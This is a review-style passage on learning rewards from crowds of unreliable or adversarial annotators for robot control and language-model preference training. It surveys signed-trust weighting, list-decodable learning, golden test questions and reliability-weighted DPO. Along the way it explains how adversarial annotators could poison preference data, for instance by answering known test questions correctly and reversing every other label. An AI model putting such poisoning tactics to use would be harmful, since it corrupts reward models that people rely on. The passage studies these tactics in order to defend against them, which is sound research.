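This drop is too large for a few unlucky runs to explain. The January paper averages its results over ten runs, and no run can score above 1,000. An average of 829 therefore means that at least seven runs scored above 500, while an average of 66 means that at most one did.

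Whether early mistakes can explain the drop depends on how the larger budget was spent. If the 10,000-comparison runs were the same as the 5,000-comparison runs but longer, most of them should have been walking well by the halfway point, so something must have gone wrong late in training. If the larger budget instead meant more comparisons in every round, the two sets of runs could have diverged at the first round. But larger early rounds should make the direction of the first update more reliable when the average reliability is positive, so early mistakes should have become rarer.

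The final score of 66 is closer to the scores from the adversarial-dominated mixture than to any successful score. Perhaps most of these runs ended with a reversed reward. A policy score alone can't distinguish a reversed reward from a merely useless one, since both can leave the robot on the ground, but the signs of the learned trusts would be strong evidence either way.

### Stable reversal and unstable policies

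The synthetic tests and the January experiment seem to disagree about crowds in which adversarial annotators outweigh reliable ones. On fixed data, training that started from zero learned the reversed reward almost every time, a very stable result. In January, however, Hosseini and colleagues wrote that mixtures without a reliable majority "remain unstable".

The scores resolve most of the conflict. With two reliable annotators and three adversarial ones, the policy's score fell steadily as the budget grew, from 36 to 28, 17 and 14, as we would expect if more comparisons made the reversed reward more certain. The erratic scores come from the two mixtures just above this one in the table. One is the tie, where the score rose to 188 and fell to 24, and the other has a reliable majority.

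On fixed data, ties led to the right reward about half the time. In the walking task, the average score never passed 188, but it would have been around 470 if half of the runs had found the right reward and learned to walk. At 10,000 comparisons, the average over ten runs was 24, so no run scored above 240.

If each run had an even chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in a thousand. Interactive training therefore seems to do worse at a tie than the synthetic tests suggest. A plausible reason is that the reward is harder to follow than its reverse. Walking requires a reward model that stays roughly right throughout training, whereas a fallen robot needs no skill to stay down, and its clips provide little useful training data for the reward model. The January method's random start doesn't explain the difference by itself, because at a tie it should favour the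 reward and its reverse equally.

So "unstable" is a fair description of the tie. When a crowd has more adversarial than reliable annotators, both the January scores and the synthetic tests show a stable failure, although the January scores cover only one such crowd.

### Signed trust against PEBBLE, RIME and MCP

In separate experiments, Hosseini and colleagues compared their method with three others, always using four annotators, three of them reliable and the fourth either adversarial or noisy. The tasks included Cheetah-Run, in which a simulated animal has to run, and two robot-arm tasks. In Door-Open the arm grasps and turns a handle, and in Sweep-Into it pushes an object into a target area.

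The three other methods don't keep track of who gave each label:

- **PEBBLE** pools all the labels with equal weight.
- **RIME**, by Cheng and colleagues (2024), looks for individual comparisons that are probably wrong and reduces their influence.
- **MCP**, by Heo and colleagues (2025), mixes existing comparisons to create additional training examples, which makes the fit less sensitive to corrupted labels.

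The researchers also trained a policy directly on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to show what perfect feedback could achieve.

With an adversarial fourth annotator on Sweep-Into, PEBBLE failed to learn a successful policy. RIME and MCP did better, but signed trust outperformed both and came close to SAC. On Door-Open, signed trust kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. In both tasks, the trust values became positive for the three reliable annotators and negative for the adversarial one. On Sweep-Into, this separation appeared early in training and lasted.

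The advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator was noisy. On Sweep-Into, signed trust and RIME both did much better than PEBBLE and MCP, and RIME matched signed trust for much of training before falling slightly behind. On Cheetah-Run, trust in the noisy annotator stayed close to zero, while trust in the reliable annotators rose to several tenths.

Counting usable labels helps explain why the type of bad annotator matters. Suppose each of the four annotators supplies 100 labels and the reliable ones are always right. If the fourth is adversarial, a perfect filter would remove its 100 wrong labels and keep 300, while signed trust could reverse those 100 and use all 400. If the fourth guesses at random, a perfect filter would remove only the 50 wrong guesses and keep 350, while signed trust would ignore all 100 and use 300. A real filter gains less from the correct guesses, because it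 keeps them for agreeing with what the reward model already predicts. We still expect filtering to compete well with signed trust when the bad labels are random, and to do worse when they are adversarial.

PEBBLE's failure on Sweep-Into is more surprising. Three reliable annotators and one adversarial one give an average reliability of 0.5, so the pooled labels are still right more often than wrong. By the inverse-square rule, pooling should need about four times as many comparisons as a perfect crowd. But the robot succeeds only if it pushes the object precisely into place, so a slightly wrong reward may produce no successes. The fixed-mixture tests compare methods at a given budget, so they don't show whether more comparisons can make up for the reversed labels or whether early errors do lasting damage. A PEBBLE run with four times the budget would test this.

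PEBBLE also serves as a partial ablation, a test that removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. If every annotator's trust is fixed at 1, the signed-trust loss becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss that PEBBLE uses, and the policy learns in the same way in both. In the January version, the difference between them therefore comes from the learned trusts and the weights calculated from them. The current version also changes the reward's starting values and splits the loss, so trust may not account for all of its improvement over ordinary PEBBLE.

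Across four control tasks, the abstract of the current version reports strong policies where PEBBLE "collapses", but it reports an improvement over methods such as RIME and MCP only in the adversarial setting. All the fixed mixtures have three reliable annotators out of four, so they test signed trust only when most annotators are reliable.

### Other tests of budgets and label errors

Several recent experiments support the favourable half of the claim, that more comparisons help when most labels are right. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models of different sizes on 300,000 comparisons. It sampled the labels randomly using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them and left an average reliability of 0.33 relative to the noiseless labels. The scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit.

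The paper suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend is clear. By the inverse-square rule, they need roughly nine times as many. But Bradley–Terry noise is mild. It mostly changes labels on close pairs, and in every pair the better option is still more likely to win, so averaging eventually removes the errors.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) varied both the number of comparisons and the share of wrong labels on DMControl's walker, but in separate experiments with differently constructed data. Performance declined gradually as the researchers removed comparisons. With fewer than 500 pairs, their method fell behind a competing one by less than 10%. Label noise made little difference until the noise ratio reached 0.2, when performance dropped noticeably. Because the experiments were separate, they don't show how many extra comparisons would make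 up for a given amount of noise.

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) tested policies trained on fixed datasets with several realistic rates of wrong labels. Their method learns a common representation of the preferred clips and rewards behaviour for resembling it. It performed more stably than the alternatives, and its learned rewards correlated more closely with the true rewards across the error rates.

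These three studies cover ordinary labelling mistakes, not crowds whose labels are mostly wrong. The Walker-Walk experiment goes beyond ordinary mistakes, but changing its mix of annotators changes both their average reliability and the number who are informative. Because its training is interactive, early errors also affect the results. A stronger test would compare pooling and signed trust in crowds with the same average reliability, with many runs at each budget.

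Erskine and colleagues did test trainers who were usually wrong, using a small Pac-Man-like game. The simulated trainers judged single actions as right or wrong, and their true accuracy was 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. An agent that estimated this accuracy did well at every level, while an agent that always assumed 80% did poorly when this was wrong. Knowing the accuracy was better than estimating it, as the best result came from the agent that assumed 80% when that was correct.

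A trainer who is right 20% of the time has a reliability of −0.6, and a system learning only from that trainer's feedback would have no way to tell that it was mostly wrong. But this agent also received the game's own reward. Its method used what the agent had learned from playing as a starting estimate of which actions were good, and could check the trainer's judgments against that estimate.

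## Recovering the right reward when reliable annotators are outnumbered

With one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones, the method of Hosseini and colleagues learned the reversed reward in nearly every synthetic run. Reversing the final scores in those runs would have given the right reward, so the trainers only needed to know which of two opposite rankings to use. Hosseini and colleagues leave sources of this information, which they call "external anchors", to future work. Other researchers have studied them for about a decade, and trainers often need surprisingly little outside information to choose the right ranking.

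### Five trusted comparisons

A trusted comparison is one labelled by a source the trainers knew to be reliable before analysing the crowd's labels. Suppose the crowd's data determine the reward except for its sign, and an expert then labels five pairs in which one clip is clearly better. The expert is right 90% of the time on such pairs and makes independent mistakes. If at least three of the five labels agree with the learned reward, the trainers keep it. Otherwise, they reverse every score and every trust value.

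The trainers choose the wrong sign only if the expert makes five, four or three mistakes:

0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00001 + 0.00045 + 0.0081 = 0.0086

That is a chance of 0.86%, whether the crowd has four annotators or four thousand. Each trusted label multiplies the odds between the two rankings by nine, but more crowd labels don't change them.

The pairs have to be clear-cut. On ordinary pairs, where the reliable annotators in the synthetic tests were right only 73% of the time, five labels would give the wrong sign 13% of the time, and getting below 1% would take 23 labels. The learned reward also has to order pairs accurately once its sign is right. If it then orders only 90% of the tested pairs correctly, the expert agrees with it 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and the chance of choosing the wrong sign rises to 4.4%.

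In interactive training, the check should come early, before a reversed reward has filled the data with clips that show little about walking.

### A short list of possible rewards

If everyone's labels follow the same ranking or its reverse, only the sign is in doubt. But real annotators can follow several different rankings. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators correctly rank a robot's gaits by speed, 40 have misread the instructions and rank them by smoothness, and 30 have agreed to promote crouching. Pooling would blend the three rankings, and no set of signed trusts could make all the labels fit one ranking. The 30 reliable annotators would still agree with each other much more than chance would predict, because they judge by the same standard. If the trainers group annotators whose labels fit a common ranking, they should find three groups, each giving a candidate reward.

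*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turns this idea into a general theory. A fraction α of the data comes from the source of interest, and the rest can be anything, including data that an adversary designed to mislead. When α is one half, the bad data can be a shifted copy of the good data, and nobody could tell which half is real. The paper therefore uses list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one of them is within some error ε of the truth.

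The list can be short because an adversary can't easily hide the good data completely. Bad data can bias the answer only slightly if they resemble the good data, and they form a separate cluster if they look very different. At most 1/α separate clusters can be as large as the good one, so there are at most three when α is 0.3.

In semi-verified learning, trainers also have a few data points known to come from the right source, which they use to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified points needed to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates. For example, suppose each wrong candidate disagrees with the right one on 30% of pairs, and the trusted labels are always correct. A wrong candidate then agrees with all of k random trusted comparisons with probability 0.7^k. With 10 candidates, 20 comparisons rule out all the wrong ones at least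 99% of the time. With 100 candidates, 26 comparisons are enough.

The conversion also works in reverse. If a method can learn from three verified points, the trainers can draw three points at random from the untrusted data, run the method, and repeat to build a long list of answers that almost certainly contains a good one. When α is 0.2, all three points are good in 0.8% of draws, so 500 draws have a 98% chance of including at least one good set.

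In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024), Lee, Williams and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They train one network with many scoring heads on the same preference data, then use a few labelled comparisons to shift weight towards the heads that predict them best. Each mistake multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37, so one bad label can't eliminate a good head. On a test of harmlessness, an equal average of the heads was right on 50.9% of pairs and the reweighted version on 57.7%. A model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3%, which suggests that the heads didn't cover the target well. Because the weights can't be negative, reweighting would not help if every head had learned a reversed reward. The trainers would have to add the reverse of each head.

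### How accurate the list can be

A guarantee that one answer is close is of little use if the allowed error is large. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of about σ/√α when α is at most one half, where σ measures the spread of the good data. Adding more untrusted data doesn't reduce this error.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can. They study data whose good part follows a normal distribution with a spread of 1 in every direction. To get one answer within ε of the true average, the list needs a length L of about

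exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

up to a constant in the exponent, and they prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Choosing from the list takes on the order of log L / ε² trusted points. The number of dimensions appears in neither formula. With α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, and ignoring constants, the list has about 2,200 entries and the choice takes about 31 trusted points. Estimating an average of 1,000 numbers equally well from trusted points alone would take about 4,000.

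In principle, a mostly bad dataset can replace a lot of trusted data. However, the algorithm's guarantee requires an untrusted dataset whose size grows exponentially with L, which is infeasible for a list of 2,200. The result removes a theoretical limit on accuracy, but trainers can't use it yet.

### A theorem about crowds

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove a result about crowds in particular. In their model, n workers rate the quality of n items from 0 to 1, and a manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items. At least αn workers are reliable, which means that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. The manager succeeds at least 99% of the time if the numbers of ratings are at least constant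 multiples of these:

ratings by each worker: 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: log(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²)

Success means selecting βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the best possible selection. The next table shows how the two requirements change:

| Change | Ratings by each worker | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many workers and items | Same | Same |
| Half the reliable fraction α | 8 times as many | Slightly more |
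| Half the allowed shortfall ε | 16 times as many | Just over 4 times as many |
| Half the selected fraction β | Twice as many | Just over twice as many |

The algorithm has to find the reliable workers without comparing them directly, because any two workers have probably rated no items in common. It works in three steps:

1. Each worker rates a small random set of items.
2. The algorithm estimates which items each worker would put at the top, using a constraint that favours a few shared patterns over many individual ones. The reliable workers' estimates come out nearly alike.
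3. The manager rates some random items. The algorithm averages the αn workers whose estimated choices best match these ratings, and selects items from that average.

The manager's ratings are necessary whenever α is below one half, because the dishonest workers could copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings with the items shuffled, and their group would look just as coherent. If α is 0.2, they could form four such groups, each as large as the reliable one. The sign ambiguity is the special case in which the copy reverses the order of the items.

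More crowd ratings can therefore make up for a smaller reliable fraction, but they can't replace the manager's ratings. The crowd is still needed because a fixed number of ratings from the manager covers almost none of a large collection.

The formulas are more useful for these comparisons than for planning a budget. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the constants, the manager needs about 880 ratings and each worker needs about 1.3 million. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number for workers is probably not optimal, whereas the manager's is close to the minimum. The theorem is also about rating items, so it does not directly guarantee anything for a reward model fitted to comparisons.

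### More labels from each annotator

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the reliable fraction can be. Each item in their model has one of two values, so an item can be a pair of clips and its value the better clip. Each worker labels r random items, and reliable workers are wrong with probability p, independently on each item. With enough workers and a fixed number of trusted labels, the trainers can recover nearly all the values if

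α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

These are the smallest reliable fractions that the formula allows:

| Labels per worker | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 39% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

When each worker answers two true-or-false questions, there are four possible pairs of answers. If more than a quarter of workers give the correct pair, at least one of the other three must come from less than a quarter, so the trainers can rule it out. Repeating this for every two questions leaves only a few substantially different solutions for the whole dataset. In the simplest example, the only pairs left for any two questions are "both true" and "both false". The correct answers are then either all true or all false, and the trainers need only one trusted label to tell which.

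When the share of reliable annotators is at or below the threshold, the unreliable ones can make every combination of answers equally common. The dataset then contains no information, however large it is. With one label per annotator, this can happen whenever at most half of the annotators are reliable, even if those annotators never make mistakes. So in the worst case, more anonymous feedback helps only when most annotators are reliable. Here "anonymous" means that nobody can tell which labels came from the same person. If the dataset records who gave each label, a smaller reliable share can be enough, and that share falls as each annotator gives more labels.

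The obstacle here is the number of workers, which has to grow roughly as the number of pairs to the power r, where r is the number of labels each worker gives. For 1,000 pairs, that is about a million workers with two labels each, or about 10¹⁵ with five.

### Comparisons with an adversarial majority

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, prove a result that uses pairwise comparisons directly. The goal is to learn a rule that classifies cases as positive or negative by whether a score passes a threshold. Some workers label single cases, and others say which of two cases is more likely to be positive. In both groups, most workers may be adversarial, and the rest are wrong at most a fraction η of the time on any question. The learner can also consult a trusted source that is always right.

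The algorithm consults the trusted source when the majority among workers is too small. Suppose 20% of workers are honest and each is wrong 1% of the time. Even if all the adversarial workers give the same wrong answer, they and the honest workers who err make up only 80.2% of the crowd, so any larger majority must include honest workers who are right. Because a sample of workers can differ by chance from the whole crowd, the algorithm accepts the majority answer only above about 95% agreement.

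When agreement is lower, the algorithm asks the trusted source, removes every worker who gave the wrong answer and starts again. Adversarial workers can stay in the crowd only by answering these questions correctly. The honest share rises with each restart, and once it reaches 70% the algorithm accepts every majority vote. The number of trusted answers needed depends on the honest share and on η, but not on the size of the dataset. Comparisons also reduce the number of single-case labels needed, because the algorithm can sort the cases first and then search for the point where labels change from negative to positive.

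The conditions are strict, however. Each removal also eliminates honest workers who erred, so the proof requires η to be less than one-sixteenth of the honest share. If 20% of workers are honest, they must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time. Chhan and colleagues cite human error rates of 12% to 37%, which are far higher. Several workers must also answer each question, whereas no two annotators labelled the same pair in the control tasks of Hosseini and colleagues.

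### When the trusted labels are wrong

A single wrong answer from the trusted source would make this algorithm remove nearly all the honest workers and keep the adversarial ones who gave the same wrong answer. The vote over five trusted comparisons is safer because it is still correct when two of them are wrong. Trainers who want to remove workers could get the same protection by asking several experts about each test case.

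Adding more experts doesn't help if they share a bias. How much damage the bias does depends on which rewards the trainers are choosing between. Suppose the experts always misjudge the 10% of pairs in which a robot stumbles. If the choice is between the right reward and its reverse, their labels will still favor the right one, because the two rewards disagree on every pair and the experts misjudge only a tenth of them. But if the choice is between the right reward and one that is reversed only for stumbles, the labels will favor the wrong one, and more labels will make the trainers more confident in it.

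Unbiased experts could have trouble with this choice too. Five randomly chosen pairs include no stumble 59% of the time, so they often contain no evidence about which reward is right. The trainers should pick pairs on which the candidate rewards disagree. Lee and colleagues offer this as an option in their method.

Trusted labels can also be wrong for the same reason as the crowd's labels. For example, if the crowd's web form swaps left and right, an expert who uses the same form will confirm the reversed reward. To notice the error, the trainers would have to record the expert's judgments some other way.

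### Test questions

Trainers can check each annotator instead of the finished reward by mixing questions with known answers into the ordinary work and using the results to set each person's starting trust. This helps when annotators have no pairs in common. In the earlier chain of ten annotators, 1,024 combinations of signs fitted the data. Trusted comparisons on a few pairs might determine only some of the annotators' signs, whereas test questions can determine each one separately.

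Test questions also take more of the crowd's time, because every annotator has to answer enough of them. Five of them give the wrong sign 13% of the time for an annotator who is right 73% of the time, and 41% of the time for one who is right 55% of the time.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study annotators who choose how much effort to make once they know how the company will test and pay them. In ordinary statistics, the chance of misjudging someone falls exponentially with the number of questions n. When annotators adjust their effort to the test, Liu and colleagues find a rate of only 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 questions to 400 gives an improvement by a factor of about 2.3.

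Liu and colleagues conclude that test questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In their experiments on the crowdwork platform Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular option. It is difficult to satisfy both criteria, though, because the pairs with the most certain answers are clear-cut and may stand out among ordinary close pairs. They also select their questions with the help of a reward model, so a bias in that model could end up in the test.

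An adversarial annotator who recognises the test questions can answer them all correctly and reverse everything else. Their measured reliability would be 1, while their true reliability on the remaining pairs would be −1. This is worse than having no test, because the trainers would trust this person most. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid the problem by having the manager rate items after the crowd has finished. Trainers can do the same with comparisons by drawing random pairs from the completed work and having an expert label them, so that nobody knows in advance which answers will be checked.

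### Annotators the trainers already know

Trainers may also have good reason to trust particular people, such as colleagues who have done similar work before. If they are 90% sure that one annotator is reliable, choosing the sign that gives this person positive trust will be right 90% of the time. With five such annotators, whose reliability is independent, choosing the sign that gives most of them positive trust will be wrong only 0.86% of the time, by the same calculation as for five trusted comparisons. This assumes that the crowd's data have already determined which of the five have matching signs.

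Knowledge about the annotators requires no new labels, but its value is easy to overestimate. Doubts about each person's reliability are seldom independent if the five annotators had the same training or read the same ambiguous instructions. Someone who was reliable on an earlier task may also misunderstand this one. A few trusted comparisons on the current task test directly for such misunderstandings.

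### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to overrule a mistaken majority without trusted labels. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it's a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than the average prediction, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

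The method could help with errors that many annotators share on one kind of clip, which a single trust value per annotator could not correct. Suppose only 30% notice a hidden stumble and choose the better clip. The 70% who miss it might predict that 90% of people will choose the worse clip, and those who notice it might predict 75%. The average prediction is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.5%. Only 70% choose the worse clip, which is less than predicted, so the method selects the better one.

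Prelec and colleagues prove that the method works in a very large sample of ideal respondents, as long as not everyone votes for the correct answer. Ideal respondents reason perfectly about probabilities, have independent evidence, and share a correct view of how people would vote if each answer were true. The method needs their predictions because even ideal respondents' votes and statements of confidence can be the same whichever answer is right.

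Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% in the general-knowledge study, the only one that used workers from Mechanical Turk. Those workers usually predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so the method could rarely overrule the majority. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested a version on answers from language models, estimating the predictions from how the models' answers varied together, and found it no better than a majority vote.

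Adversarial annotators can manipulate the method by voting for the worse clip and predicting that few others will. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment rule that favors honest predictions, but the money may not matter to someone who wants to sabotage the learned reward.

Honest misunderstandings can also make the method fail. Suppose three-quarters of annotators misread the question and choose the worse clip, and everyone expects 90% of the others to agree with them. The average prediction for the worse clip is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. The actual share is 75%, so the wrong answer is surprisingly popular. Whenever both sides are equally confident that others agree with them, the method returns the majority's answer. It can overrule a majority only if the minority knows something about the majority's mistake, and annotators who don't realise that others have read the question differently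 lack that knowledge.

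## Evidence from language models on the number and accuracy of labels

Most preference data is now used to train language models. Unlike a simulated robot, a language model has already learned a great deal from text before anyone compares its answers, so the comparisons mainly steer abilities it already has. A few accurate labels can therefore have a large effect, but it is less clear what large numbers of inaccurate ones add.

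### Quantity and accuracy varied separately

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) trained reward models in more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and generated labels that were right with probability σ(β × d), where d is the size of the gap between two answers' scores and β sets how careful the annotator is. To test a new reward model, they had a language model write 500 answers to a prompt, picked the answer that the new model scored highest, and looked up its true score.

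One set of runs used 40,000 comparisons and varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Another kept β at 1 and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. Performance fell as errors increased and generally rose with more comparisons, but the size of both effects depended on the fitting method. The usual Bradley–Terry fit did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, its performance fell more than that of a simpler method that predicts separately for each answer whether it won. The simpler method also improved more consistently as the number of comparisons increased.

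These error rates correspond to average reliabilities between 0.90 and 0.24. By the inverse-square rule, trainers would need about 14 times as many of the worst labels as of the best. But under the formula, labels are right at least half the time on every pair, so the 12,000 runs don't test the part of the claim about labels that are wrong more often than right.

A large dataset can also contain little information if the trainers pair answers of similar quality. When Sun and colleagues did this with answers to the same prompt, the reward model often learned nothing useful. Pairing answers to different prompts worked much better. Two random answers to the same prompt were about as close in quality as the deliberately matched ones, so ordinary datasets probably have this problem too.

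### Twelve million unchecked pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and used them to train reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. In an experiment on an early version of the collection, they started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked set. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve it. When they added only comparisons that passed their checks, the average benchmark score kept rising, with the largest gain in the stage that added the most data.

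Annotators first verified a limited number of comparisons under strict rules, which required them to look up factual claims and to have a language model run any code. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide. For the remaining millions of pairs, Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified labels and used it, along with other automatic judges, to decide which existing labels to keep.

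The annotators' working conditions made a large difference to how much their data improved the reward model. The same people checked three similar batches of data, each under different conditions. The reward model scored 71.0 before this extra data. It reached 71.4 when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 74.2 when they followed the full rules and could use search engines and other tools. An annotator's reliability therefore depends partly on working conditions.

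Liu and colleagues also reversed labels that had failed the checks and added them to the training data. This improved the reward model at every stage. For the final version with 8 billion parameters, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The discarded labels must have been wrong more often than right, since reversing them would not have helped otherwise.

The discarded labels need not have come from adversarial annotators. If an annotator is right on 80% of pairs and a perfect filter removes the other 20%, every discarded label is wrong even though the annotator is quite reliable. Reversing the discarded labels works because the filter has already found the errors, and here the filter ultimately depended on human-verified labels.

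The 12 million unchecked pairs also came from datasets without human labels, and language models had labelled many of these datasets. The result is therefore strong evidence that mass-produced labels can add nothing, but weaker evidence about labels from large crowds of people. The cause is also unclear. The extra labels may have been wrong too often, or the extra pairs may have repeated what the model had already learned from the seed data.

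### Cheap and accurate labels on one budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, had earlier studied how to divide a budget between accurate and cheap labels. They used yes-or-no questions about texts, not preferences. An accurate label cost one imaginary dollar and a cheap one, which came from a small language model, cost ten cents. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the accurate ones. These were the best divisions they found at four budgets:

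| Budget | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose call the three resulting regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. When the budget is too small to buy enough accurate labels to teach the task, trainers should buy only cheap ones. With a medium budget they should buy both kinds, and with a large budget only accurate ones.

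The inverse-square rule alone would not predict this pattern. In one of their experiments, the cheap labels were right 70% of the time, for a reliability of 0.4. Under the rule, about six of these labels should be worth one perfect label, and ten cost as much as one perfect label. If their errors were independent, the cheap labels would be the better buy at every budget. They probably stop being the better buy because the small model repeats the same mistakes, and more labels from it cannot correct them.

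Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, reached 92% accuracy on a set of exam questions after ten accurate examples. Liu and colleagues have since combined cheap and accurate labels on a much larger scale, for preferences. But they used the accurate labels to filter and correct the cheap ones, which can achieve more than training on both.

### Better uses for unreliable comparisons

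If a task is too difficult for annotators, they may be unable to label it accurately however much they are paid. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated this by having small language models supervise larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and safe answers to instructions. The small model first wrote example answers (demonstrations) for the larger model to imitate, then compared pairs of the larger model's answers. The researchers used these comparisons for DPO.

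Imitation worked fairly well, and the larger model became more accurate than its supervisor. DPO then improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. DPO helped on the mathematics problems when a perfect judge supplied the comparisons, so inaccurate labels were at least part of the problem.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty that DPO uses to keep a model close to its starting point. With a weak penalty, the model learned to exploit errors in the comparisons. With a strong one, it couldn't change enough to unlearn the mistakes it had copied from the demonstrations. They therefore used the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead:

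1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Let each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing one if it loses. At most 15% of the demonstrations change in each round.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the repaired demonstrations, and repeat.

This method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Replacing demonstrations without asking for comparisons made the model worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful when replacing demonstrations.

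Ye and colleagues note that the demonstrations improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time, which is the familiar condition of positive average reliability. The exact threshold depends on how often the new answers are right compared with the old ones. Suppose that on 30 of 100 prompts only the new answer is right, and on 20 only the old one is. An annotator who is right 60% of the time would make 18 good replacements and 8 bad ones. At 40% accuracy, there would be 12 of each, so the break-even point here is 40%. It would be above 50% if the new answers were right less often than the old ones.

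The researchers repeated the comparison with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. One worker explained a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that is missing from maps, and another worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. After two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each, repairing the demonstrations had again helped more than DPO. However, the results most resembled those of the simulations with poor demonstrations and accurate comparisons, so the time limit probably didn't make the workers' comparisons very unreliable. DPO was also the only preference-learning method they tested, and a method with a separate reward model might work better.

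### Estimating reliability for language models

None of these experiments distinguishes between individual annotators. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do so by adding the correctness channel of Crowd-BT to DPO and three similar algorithms. For each label, their method calculates the chance that it is right:

c × p / [c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

Here c is the annotator's estimated accuracy and p is the probability that the language model gives to the annotator's choice. If c is 0.8 and p is 0.6, the label has an 86% chance of being right. If p is instead 0.1, the chance falls to 31%, and training pushes the model mostly towards the answer the annotator rejected. The method then sets c to the average probability that the annotator's labels are right, and repeats the process. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, the method raised win rates by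 up to 7 percentage points.

The method's initial estimate of every annotator's accuracy is between 0.5 and 1, so it starts by assuming that nobody is adversarial. Cao and colleagues prove that it can recover each annotator's true accuracy, but their theorem assumes that the language model already matches the true preferences, so it doesn't resolve the sign ambiguity.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose RGPO, a method that estimates reliability before training. They applied it to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, several of whom labelled each pair. RGPO uses a version of Dawid and Skene's model with three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It drops pairs that are probably ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

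An equal vote labeled 12% of the pairs as ties, while RGPO labeled 29% as ties, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer comparisons. Even so, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters won 46.6% of its matches on the Arena-Hard benchmark after RGPO, against 43.7% after ordinary DPO. With the new labels but without the weights, it won 45.4%. However, a Qwen model's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

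Such methods need to know who gave each label, and many public datasets don't record this. HelpSteer2, the other dataset in the study, lists several labels for each pair without identifying the annotators. Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. The first labels on two pairs may come from different people, so the estimates describe positions in a list more than individuals. RGPO still improved most results, perhaps because it also gives less weight to pairs with much disagreement, which it can do without knowing who gave each label. But when datasets leave out annotators' identities, trainers lose information that could let them manage without a reliable majority.

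*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) avoids the problem by giving each comparison its own weight. A weight of 1 keeps the label, one-half removes its effect and 0 reverses it. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, lowers the weight of labels that strongly contradict the fitted model, and trains again. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

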